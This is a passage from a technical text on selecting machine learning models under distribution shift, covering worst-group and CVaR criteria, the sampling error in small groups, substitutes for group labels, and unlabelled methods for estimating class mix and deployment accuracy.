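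If the groups are unknown, the developer can protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source data. The worst of these consists of the examples with the highest losses, and the average loss on them is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With 1,000 validation examples and α = 20%, the developer sorts the losses and averages the largest 200. An equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(f) = min over η: η + E[max(loss − η, 0)] / α,

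where the best η is the loss that separates the worst share α from the rest. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove that CVaR is at least as high as the risk on any group of share α or more. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low worst-group risk, even if nobody knows what the groups are.

A third option is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance ρ of the source. One common distance is half the average squared difference between the importance weight and 1:

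D(Q, P) = ½ E_P[(w(x, y) − 1)²].

For small ρ, the worst-case loss over this ball is the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. As with importance weighting, only the frequency of the source examples can change, so this type of ball offers no protection against a new kind of request. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance also allow the inputs to change. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) connects Wasserstein balls with protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes.

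### How large to make the set

Michel and colleagues point out that the set must be large enough to contain the distributions of interest, but that if it is too large, it may include some on which no model can do well. The rule makes the same choice as ordinary validation when the set is very small, but when the set is very large, the choice can depend on an implausible distribution, or every candidate can look equally bad.

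Sets of distributions that offer the same guarantee can differ greatly in size. Suppose a candidate has an error of 5% and the developer wants to protect every group that makes up at least 20% of the source data. CVaR gives a worst-case error of 25%. Zhai and colleagues show that a ball with ρ = ½(1/α − 1)², which is 8 here, also covers all such groups. But the worst-case error over that ball is 92%, because the ball includes distributions on which the candidate's mistakes are 18 times as common as in the source data.

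When the distribution is a mixture of groups, a natural measure of a shift's size is the share of inputs that could move from one group to another. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses this share and the range of the group risks to bound the change in overall risk. If at most 10% of inputs move and a candidate's error ranges from 4% to 30% across groups, its overall error can rise by at most 2.6 percentage points.

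The developer can also plot each candidate's worst-case loss as the set grows, which avoids fixing the set's size in advance. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) draws such curves. Each starts at the expected loss, and its initial slope measures how sensitive the decision is to errors in the assumed distribution. Suppose one candidate has an average loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and another has 0.34 with 0.4. By the formula for small balls, the first has the lower worst-case loss until √(2ρ) reaches 0.2, or ρ = 0.02. A ball of that size allows a group to grow from 10% of the source data to 16% of deployment. If group shares in the logs have shifted by more than that, the second candidate is the safer choice.

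Zhai and colleagues found that training with CVaR did not work well when α was set to the share of the smallest group that matters, which seems the natural choice. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of CelebA, but the best results came with α between 10% and 25%. They blame outliers, including wrongly labeled examples, which have high losses and so are overrepresented among the worst cases. They suspect that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise of this kind, so more than half of the worst 0.8% could be noise. A developer who selects by CVaR should therefore read the worst cases before trusting the score.

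### Why CVaR does not change a ranking by error rate

CVaR cannot improve on average error if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose a candidate has error e. Its worst 20% of cases contain all its mistakes if e is below 20%, and nothing but mistakes otherwise. The error on these cases is therefore

min(1, e / 0.2).

Candidates with errors of 4% and 6% get scores of 20% and 30%, so they keep their order. Candidates with errors of 22% and 35% both get 100%, so they tie. CVaR can create such ties but never reverses a ranking.

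Hu and colleagues prove the same for balls based on any of a broad family of divergences, including the one above. A developer who chooses settings by worst-case error over such a ball therefore chooses the ones with the lowest error on the source distribution. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss and partly to the ball, which lets weight move to any mistakes, even ones that have nothing in common.

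Group labels can distinguish between models that have the same CVaR. Suppose two models both have an error of 5%. The first is wrong on half of a group that makes up 10% of the data and right everywhere else, while the second is wrong on 5% of every group. With α = 10%, both have a CVaR of 50%, but the worst-group error is 50% for the first and 5% for the second.

### Selecting without knowledge of the groups

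This equivalence doesn't hold for losses that depend on a model's confidence, such as the log loss, so CVaR computed with them can rank candidates differently from average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues tested whether this helps. They trained models on CelebA in five ways, saved the model after each of 30 passes through the data, and used four rules to choose among the saved models. One rule used group labels to choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy. The others used average accuracy, CVaR, and a version of CVaR that first discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses. The table gives worst-group test accuracy over 16 overlapping groups. The training methods marked "trimmed" also discard the highest losses.

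| Training method | Group labels | Average accuracy | CVaR | Trimmed CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR, trimmed | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Ball | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Ball, trimmed | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Selecting by CVaR did better than selecting by average accuracy only for the two methods that trained on a ball, and those results varied by up to 12 points either way. Without group labels, no combination of training method and selection rule did better than ordinary training with selection by average accuracy. The best robust method reached 72.2% when selected with group labels but at most 45.4% without them, so nearly all its advantage depended on the selection rule. CVaR is an upper bound on the worst-group risk, so the candidate with the lowest CVaR may not have the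 lowest worst-group risk.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from Hu and colleagues' theorem that if nothing is known about the groups, no rule can be provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. For any other rule, there is some division into groups where its choice does no better on its worst group than the most accurate model does on its own. To see why, let f be the model with the lowest average error, e_f, and let g be another rule's choice, with average error e_g. If every group has a share of at least α, f's error on any group is at most min(1, e_f/α). If one group of share α contains as many of g's mistakes as possible, g's error on that group is min(1, e_g/α). This is at least as high as f's error on any group, because e_g ≥ e_f.

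The result rules out a guarantee for every possible division into groups, but some rule may still do better on the divisions that matter in practice.

### Sampling error in the worst group

When the groups are known, the estimate of worst-group error is usually too high because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a candidate's true error is 10% in each of five groups, with 100 validation examples per group. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 3 points, and the highest of the five averages about 13.5%. Dividing the same 500 examples into ten equal groups raises that average to about 16.5%.

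This bias can reverse a ranking. A second candidate might have an error of 12% in one group and 3% in the other four. With five groups of 100, its estimated worst-group error averages about 12%, because the same group is almost always the worst. The rule will therefore tend to select this candidate over the first, although its true worst-group error is 2 points higher.

The worst group is often hard to identify. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) measured how often prediction sets contained the correct answer in each of four groups. When each group had its own threshold, the most frequent worst group ranked last in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups were worst equally often.

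Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they often determine which model is chosen. The table shows a hypothetical comparison with 95% confidence intervals calculated using Wilson's method. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across many small groups, uses the same method for accuracy.

| Group | Examples | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4,000 | 5.0% (4.4–5.7) | 6.0% (5.3–6.8) |
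| Medium | 1,000 | 9.0% (7.4–10.9) | 10.0% (8.3–12.0) |
| Small | 40 | 20.0% (10.5–34.8) | 15.0% (7.1–29.1) |

The worst-group rule selects G because G makes six mistakes on the small group and F makes eight, even though G makes 50 more mistakes than F on the other two groups. If both models' true error on the small group were 17.5% and their mistakes were independent, a difference of two or more mistakes would appear in about two out of three samples.

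Groups this small are common. In the diabetes data used by *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the groups formed by combining attributes had fewer than 25 examples. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) resamples the test data 1,000 times and finds the worst group again in each sample. The resulting interval includes the uncertainty about which group is worst, unlike an interval for the group that happened to be worst in the original data, but resampling does not remove the bias.

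Comparing many candidates adds a second source of luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this with prompts for a language model, Gemma 3 12B. They measured how much the best prompt improved worst-group accuracy over a starting prompt, averaging the accuracies on the two classes within each group. They then estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce:

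1. Resample the test examples 4,000 times, using the same resamples for every prompt.
2. In each resample, compute every prompt's gain and subtract the gain it had on the full test set, so that no prompt has a real advantage.
3. Record the largest remaining gain in each resample, and average these.

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments grouped by the identities they mention, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck alone. On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions in ten genres of text, the best of 33 gained 3.8 points against 1.4 expected from luck, so at least part of that gain was probably real. Across the three datasets, the gain from luck was about three times as large for worst-group accuracy as for accuracy over the whole test set.

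The number of groups also mattered. When Marchenko and Somov divided the same MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of prompts with a statistically significant gain fell from 17 to none, although the predictions had not changed.

The worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, which had started with the lowest accuracy. German then became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which could have been chance. A developer should also report how each candidate changes the score on the group that was worst under the current model.

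### Making the comparison more reliable

The most direct remedy is to label more examples from the small group. In the example, F and G differ by 5 points on that group, with a standard error of about 8.5 points if their mistakes are independent. With 400 examples, the standard error would be 2.7 points.

If the developer can't get more labels, they can set a minimum group size. Michel and colleagues merged all groups with fewer than 100 test examples into one. In the example, merging the small group with the medium one gives errors of 9.4% for F and 10.2% for G, so the rule selects F. But the merged score doesn't show that F may fail on a fifth of the small group.

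Pooling keeps the groups separate but uses data from the other groups in each group's estimate. The structured regression study does this for groups that combine several attributes, so that results for older patients and for women can inform the estimate for older women. A simpler method moves each noisy estimate towards the candidate's overall error. If the small group's estimates move halfway, they become 13.0% for F and 10.9% for G, and the rule still selects G. If they move four-fifths of the way, the medium group has the highest error for both models and the rule selects F. The developer therefore has to judge how different the small group is likely to be, and should choose the amount of pooling before seeing which model it favours.

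Another option is a soft worst-case score, which counts several bad groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, sort the groups from worst to best and add up the losses of the worst k with decreasing weights:

score = Σ loss_(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k.

The weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed the score for data such as product reviews, where each user is a group. One of their datasets has 1,334 validation users with about 75 reviews each, and none of these users appears in the test data. The worst validation user matters little in that setting, and they report that the soft score selects better models than the hard minimum.

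A soft score suits many similar groups better than a few distinct ones. In the example, with errors in per cent, it gives F a score of 28.2 and G a score of 24.3, so the small group still determines the choice. Marchenko and Somov found that smoothed scores gave more repeatable results than the minimum, but mainly because the smoothed scores ranked prompts almost as the average did. They conclude that smoothing is not a remedy.

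### Substitutes for group labels

Selection needs group labels only on the validation data. *ProME* (2026), a recent method that infers groups for training, still relies on true group labels in validation to choose its model. Labelling even this data can be a lot of work if the developer picks examples at random. The smallest group in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, makes up 0.3% of the training images, so finding 100 examples would mean labelling about 33,000 images. Searching directly for members of the group takes much less work.

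The benefit of group labels varies between datasets. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares ordinary training without group labels to a robust method that uses them in both training and validation. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the robust method, rising from 57.6% to 88.9% on CelebA but only from 63.2% to 70.0% on CivilComments.

Accuracy on the worst class is the easiest substitute to measure, because the developer already has the class labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points lower worst-group accuracy was under two of these rules than under the best possible choice.

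| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is informative because a class's accuracy is an average over its groups. If a model recognises only 40% of blond people, its accuracy on at least one group of blond people is 40% or lower. The advantage was above 10 points on the first four datasets, which Yang and colleagues classify as having imbalanced classes, and below 5 on the other two. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a good substitute when the vulnerable group belongs to a rare class, but it can miss a small group within a common class.

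Worst-class accuracy also depends on how readily a model predicts each class. In Marchenko and Somov's CivilComments test, 31 of the 36 prompts significantly changed worst-class accuracy, but none significantly improved the average accuracy of the two classes. Most only made the model more or less likely to label a comment toxic. The developer should therefore set every classifier's decision threshold by the same method before comparing their worst-class accuracy.

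Clusters can also stand in for groups. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, cluster images by visual features such as texture and colour, and treat each combination of cluster and class as a group. They use these groups to train a model and choose its settings. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 42.4% for ordinary training and 85.7% for robust training with true group labels. On Waterbirds, which pairs pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, the clusters matched the true backgrounds for up to 93% of images. Such results depend on the features capturing the harmful difference, and clusters based on colour and texture would probably not separate patients by their hospital's referral policy.

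Michel and colleagues generate the difficult distributions instead. They train a second model, the adversary, alongside the classifier to give more weight to the kinds of text the classifier does badly on. They save both models at regular intervals, score each saved classifier by its highest weighted loss under any saved adversary, and choose the classifier with the lowest score. They also discard adversaries that have moved too far from the source data, which limits the size of the uncertainty set.

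They tested this on film reviews in which the meaningless opening "so," appeared in 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. Stopping training at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Their rule gave 31%, and a rule that used the true group labels gave 51%. When they used the same three rules to choose settings instead of a stopping point, the results were much closer, at 31%, 36% and 38% respectively.

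### The average accuracy given up

Robust training can lower average accuracy substantially. On the film reviews, training with the true groups raised worst-group accuracy from 2% to 68% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 78%. Changing only the selection criterion usually lowers average accuracy less, because the candidate models are the same. In the CelebA experiment of Zhai and colleagues, choosing among ordinarily trained models by worst-group instead of average accuracy raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points.

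Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how far the mix could shift. Suppose a share s of deployment inputs comes from the worst group and the rest follows the source mix. If the same group is worst under both choices, the worst-group rule is better when 8.1s exceeds 0.6(1 − s), or when s is above about 7%. For the tweet classifiers of Michel and colleagues, which gained 14.5 points on the worst group and lost 2.8 on average, the break-even share is about 16%. A developer who considers a shift that large implausible should use a smaller uncertainty set.

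Choosing a model for its worst-group accuracy can reduce precision as well as average accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of their predictions of some class were correct. A diagnostic model chosen this way may therefore miss fewer sick patients in a neglected group but raise more false alarms.

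## Using unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate the domain mix and the accuracy

A developer who can observe deployment inputs doesn't have to protect against every plausible mix, because the inputs help to identify the actual one. Importance weighting uses them to give each source example its own weight. The developer can also use them for something simpler, such as estimating how common each class or domain is in deployment, or how accurate each candidate is likely to be there. The estimated mix can be used directly in the break-even calculation, and a developer who estimates accuracy doesn't need to know the mix. Every method here depends on some assumption about the shift, because unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine accuracy.

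### Estimating how common each class is

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of positives in the source data and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. In deployment it flags 26% of inputs. The prevalence is not 26%, because some flags are false alarms and the classifier misses some positives. If the prevalence is π, then

0.26 = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π),

and therefore

π = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%.

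This calculation assumes label shift, meaning that the prevalence may change but positives and negatives each look the same as before. The classifier's catch rate and false-positive rate then carry over to deployment, and only the prevalence is unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that the estimate approaches the true prevalence as the samples grow. This holds even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, because the formula corrects for its known error rates.

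A better classifier still gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 deployment inputs, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.80 gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the prevalence. A classifier that caught 60% of positives and flagged 40% of negatives would flag 44% of the same inputs. Its formula divides by only 0.20, so its prevalence estimate would have a standard error of 7.8 points.

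These figures assume that the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates are exact. If the false-positive rate in deployment is 15%, flagging 26% of inputs implies a prevalence of 14.7%. Such errors matter most when positives are rare, as harmful requests usually are. If the classifier flags clearly fewer than 10% of inputs, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which means the false-positive rate has changed.

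The prevalence estimate can change which candidate the developer deploys. Let A be the classifier above, and let B miss 25% of positives but flag only 4% of negatives. On source data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, A's error is 10% and B's is 14.5%. At a prevalence of 20%, A's error is still 10%, but B's is 0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 4% = 8.2%. B is better whenever the prevalence is below about 29%. The estimate of 20% is five standard errors below that threshold, so sampling error is unlikely to affect the choice.

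Comparing the candidates' prevalence estimates also tests the label shift assumption. If the other classifier's estimate is 20%, B should flag about 18% of deployment inputs under label shift. If B flags 30% instead, its own error rates imply a prevalence of 37%. The two estimates can't both be right, and at least one class has probably changed in appearance. Matching estimates are less conclusive, since a change may affect both classifiers in the same way.

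### Several classes

With several classes, the developer needs the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for inputs of each true class. Suppose a model sorts messages into billing, technical and other:

| Predicted class | True billing | True technical | True other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Technical | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 70% |

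In deployment it labels 27% of messages billing, 45% technical and 28% other. With true shares b, t and o, this gives one equation per row:

0.27 = 0.8b + 0.1t + 0.2o
0.45 = 0.1b + 0.8t + 0.1o
0.28 = 0.1b + 0.1t + 0.7o.

The solution is 20% billing, 50% technical and 30% other. In matrix form, if M is the confusion matrix and μ lists the predicted shares, the true shares are M⁻¹μ. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) replaces M with the joint frequency of each pair of predicted and true classes in the source data. The same calculation then gives the importance weight of each class.

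The inverse exists only if the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes. If technical and other messages get the same mix of predictions, collecting more deployment messages won't help to separate their shares. If the mixes differ only slightly, small sampling errors can produce large errors in the estimated shares, which can even be negative. A regularised version of the method pulls the weights towards 1, which makes the estimates steadier but biases them towards no shift.

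The developer can also estimate the shares by maximum likelihood. The developer starts with the source shares and adjusts the classifier's probabilities for each deployment input to match those shares. Averaging the adjusted probabilities gives new shares, and the developer repeats the process until the shares stop changing. This method uses more information than the predicted classes alone, but unlike the confusion-matrix method, it requires the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated.

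### Estimating the mix of domains

The same equations can estimate the domain mix. The developer trains a classifier to predict which known domain an input came from, measures its confusion matrix on held-out source data, and runs the classifier on the deployment inputs. This assumes that inputs from each domain have the same distribution in deployment as in the source data.

Suppose the message-routing company from the earlier example uses this method and estimates that 60% of messages come from existing customers, 15% from business clients and 25% from the new market. Candidate A's expected error is then 0.60 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 11.4%. B's is 9.6% and C's is 12.3%, so the company should deploy B. The estimate of 25% doesn't have to be very accurate, because B is the best choice for any new-market share between 14% and about 59%.

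The developer can also estimate the mix without a domain classifier, by finding the combination of known domains whose inputs best match the deployment inputs. For example, if business messages average 60 words, other messages average 20, and deployment messages average 30, a quarter of deployment messages are from businesses. In practice, the developer would match many such statistics at once.

Error estimates can be inaccurate even when the mixture's inputs closely match the target's. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data*, measure the distance between the target and a mixture by their discrepancy, the largest difference in loss that any model under consideration would show between them. If the discrepancy is at most 1 percentage point, each candidate's estimated error is within 1 point of its true error, and a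 candidate that leads by more than 2 points is better on the target. But calculating the discrepancy requires target labels. Mansour and colleagues warn that choosing the mixture by an ordinary measure of distance between distributions has poor theoretical guarantees. Their method uses a small labelled target sample. Deng, Kuzborskij and Mahdavi (2023), in *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation*, also estimate the mixture weights from losses on labelled target data.

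### When deployment includes a new domain

These methods divide all deployment inputs among the known domains, even inputs that belong to none of them. Suppose the company knows only about existing customers and business clients, and its domain classifier is right 90% of the time for each. In reality, 60% of messages come from existing customers, 20% from business clients and 20% from automated software, and the classifier labels 70% of the automated messages as business. It therefore labels 38% of all messages as business, and the correction gives a business share of (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 35%.

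Under the estimated mix, the error is 6.1% for A and 7.7% for B. If A misdirects 40% of automated messages and B misdirects 15%, the true errors are 12.4% for A and 9.0% for B. The company would deploy A, the worse model, and couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation, because one equation with one unknown always has a solution.

Extra statistics can reveal the problem. Suppose half of business messages and a tenth of other messages have attachments. If the company estimates from message length that a quarter of messages are from businesses, it should expect about 20% of all messages to have attachments. If 45% do, no mix of the two domains explains both the message lengths and the attachment rate. The company should then read the messages that fit the two domains worst and label some as a new domain.

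### When classes and features change together

Real shifts often combine several changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on performance estimation has relied on strong assumptions about the source of the change. It studies cases where the population changes and data quality problems appear at the same time.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after training, the share of customers leaving has risen in some states and fallen in others. This is neither label shift, because the mix of states among customers who leave has changed, nor covariate shift, because the same customer's chance of leaving has changed. If the rises and falls cancel out, a label-shift method that uses only the overall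 share would detect no change.

Their method assumes that the label and a few features shift, while the distribution of the other features given these stays the same. It weights the source examples so that their inputs resemble the deployment inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and those few features. It then estimates the candidate's deployment loss by averaging its weighted losses on the source examples. The weights also show which features changed, such as the customer's state. On datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It cannot work if too many features shift, because the remaining ones don't contain enough information to identify the change.

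### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated on deployment inputs, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so the developer can estimate accuracy without labels. But neural networks are often overconfident. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues found in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that average confidence overestimated accuracy.

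Their alternative, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − deployment confidence).

If a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on source data, and 85% average confidence in deployment, its estimated deployment accuracy is 80%, because the method assumes that the model is overconfident by the same 5 points in both places. If its true deployment accuracy is 70%, it is overconfident by 15 points there, and the estimate is 10 points too high.

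Guillory and colleagues also used labelled images with artificial distortions to fit a regression that predicts the loss of accuracy from the fall in confidence. Assuming that ImageNet models kept their source accuracy would have overestimated their accuracy by 23 points on average across several natural shifts. On several of these shifts, the regression reduced prediction error by more than 46% compared with other methods. But the fitted relation may not apply to other kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues fitted the regression on images of the kinds of animal a model had seen in training and tested it on new kinds. It reduced the average error of the estimates from 24 points to 13, which is still large.

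Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence instead. The developer:

1. measures the model's error on source validation data;
2. finds the confidence threshold below which the same share of validation examples falls;
3. uses the share of deployment inputs below that threshold as the estimated deployment error.

For example, suppose a model gets two of ten validation examples wrong, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.75 leaves two examples below it, which matches the number of errors, though they need not be the two that the model got wrong. On ten deployment inputs, the confidences are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.51. Four are below 0.75, so the estimated error is 40% and the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence would give 80%, and difference of confidences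 74%. Real samples would have to be much larger, but the example shows how much the methods' estimates can differ on the same data.

The method assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold continues to match the error rate. Garg and colleagues tested this by keeping one model per dataset and changing the target data. They first calibrated each model on source data. For these results, the method uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a related measure of confidence. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

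| Target data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images, new times and regions | 2.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Animals, new kinds in each class | 11.4 | 25.7 | 26.1 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the classes contained new kinds of animal. This case resembles the new-domain problem, and a developer would especially want a reliable estimate here.

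### Confident errors from shortcuts

An error estimate based on confidence misses mistakes that the model makes confidently. Suppose a model that recognises blond hair has learned to associate it with women. Its source error is 5%, so the threshold is set to leave 5% of validation images below it. In deployment, blond men make up 30% of images, and the model calls 60% of them "not blond" with confidence above the threshold. If no image of a blond man falls below the threshold and results on the other images are unchanged, the estimated error is 0.70 × 5 = 3.5%, while the true error is 3.5 + 0.30 × 60 = 21.5%.

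This can also reverse a ranking. A candidate that relies less on the shortcut may be less confident about blond men because it uses both the hair and the face. More of its images then fall below the threshold, so its estimated accuracy is lower even though its true accuracy is higher.

Shortcuts do not always cause this failure. Garg and colleagues prove that in a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly however often the shortcut points to the wrong class. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same distribution within each class. If that feature's range shrinks, so that clear cases disappear, the method overestimates accuracy.

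Some methods check the predictions against something other than the model's confidence, such as the class proportions in the source data. Confidence optimal transport estimates error by measuring how much the predicted probabilities would have to change to become definite labels in those proportions. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a related method stayed accurate as the detectors' predictions shifted, with most estimates within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, while average confidence was more sensitive to the shift. But such methods assume that the class proportions stay roughly the same in deployment. If every deployment image shows a blond person, a perfect model predicts "blond" every time, and the method counts this departure from the source proportions as error.

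In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's accuracy by combining its predictions with those of a general pretrained model and measuring how closely the original model agrees with the combined predictions. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods. The general model can help detect a confident mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

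### Agreement on the line

Another method uses the predictions of several models. Source and target accuracy often lie close to a straight line after the Φ⁻¹ transformation, but finding that line directly requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between neural networks often follows almost the same line. Two models agree on an input if they predict the same class, so the developer can measure agreement without labels.

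The simple version of the method has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on source validation data.
2. For each pair of models, measure how often they agree on source inputs and on deployment inputs.
3. Transform these agreement rates with Φ⁻¹, fit a straight line to them, and check how closely they follow it.
4. If the fit is good, use the line's slope and intercept to convert each model's source accuracy into an estimated deployment accuracy.

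For example, suppose the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with 90% source accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.28. Its transformed deployment accuracy is then 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, or an estimated deployment accuracy of 80%. The same calculation gives an estimate of 83% for a model with 92% source accuracy.

Because the same rising line applies to every model, this version always ranks the candidates in order of source accuracy. The developer can use it to judge whether the leader is good enough to release, but not to find a better candidate. For selection, its main use is the check in step 3. Baek and colleagues recommend choosing by source accuracy only if agreement follows a line closely.

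Their fuller version can change the order because it uses each pair's own agreement in deployment. Write z for the Φ⁻¹ transformation, P for the source and Q for deployment. For candidates f and g, it sets

½[z(acc_Q(f)) + z(acc_Q(g))] = z(agr_Q(f, g)) + a{½[z(acc_P(f)) + z(acc_P(g))] − z(agr_P(f, g))},

where acc is accuracy, agr is agreement and a is the slope of the fitted line. Only the two deployment accuracies on the left are unknown. Each pair of candidates supplies one equation, so three candidates are enough to solve for all the accuracies, and with more the developer finds the values that fit best.

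Baek and colleagues tested the method on 50 ImageNet models and at least 150 models for each of the other shifts. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the method and of thresholded confidence. The second column gives R², the share of the variation in transformed agreement that the line explains.

| Target data | R² of agreement | Agreement on the line (fuller version) | Thresholded confidence |
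|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The method was less accurate on wildlife and tumour images, which could be predicted from the poor fits there. Confidence-based methods don't include such a check. But nobody has proved that agreement and accuracy must follow the same line. Baek and colleagues found that they did for neural networks but not for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

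The models also have to make mistakes that differ enough. This is a serious limitation when all the candidates are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, as they often are now. If two versions share most of their errors, they may keep agreeing in deployment while both become less accurate, and estimates from the line will substantially understate the decline. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making fine-tuned versions differ. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error of the accuracy estimates was 15% when each version started with a different random final layer, 37% when the versions saw the training data in different orders, and 36% when they trained on different subsets. Language models fine-tuned from several base models also showed the agreement pattern.

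If most candidates share a shortcut, the one candidate that avoids it disagrees with the majority on exactly the inputs where the majority is wrong. The fuller version of the method counts this disagreement as lower accuracy, so it may rank the best candidate last.

### Ranking candidates and predicting accuracy

Accurate estimates for each candidate can still lead to the wrong choice between them. Suppose two candidates' true accuracies differ by 1 point, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimates then have about a 41% chance of putting the candidates in the wrong order. But an error that all the candidates share doesn't change their order.

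Studies also differ in what they hold fixed. Garg and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the target, so their results show how well the methods identify the deployments where a given model will do badly. A developer choosing a model has one target and many candidates. Even if confidence is a good guide to where a given model will do badly, it can be a poor guide to which candidate is best, because candidates differ in how overconfident they are.

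Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the second problem in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. They compared ten methods that score models without target labels. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. Each dataset's pool of models included different architectures, whereas some earlier studies compared only models with the same architecture and found correlations above 0.95.

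The next table gives the correlations for three methods on nine of the datasets. It also gives the number of methods, out of ten, with a correlation above 0.7, the level that Yu and colleagues considered effective.

| Target data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Difference of confidences | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 9 |
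| Objects on new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 5 |
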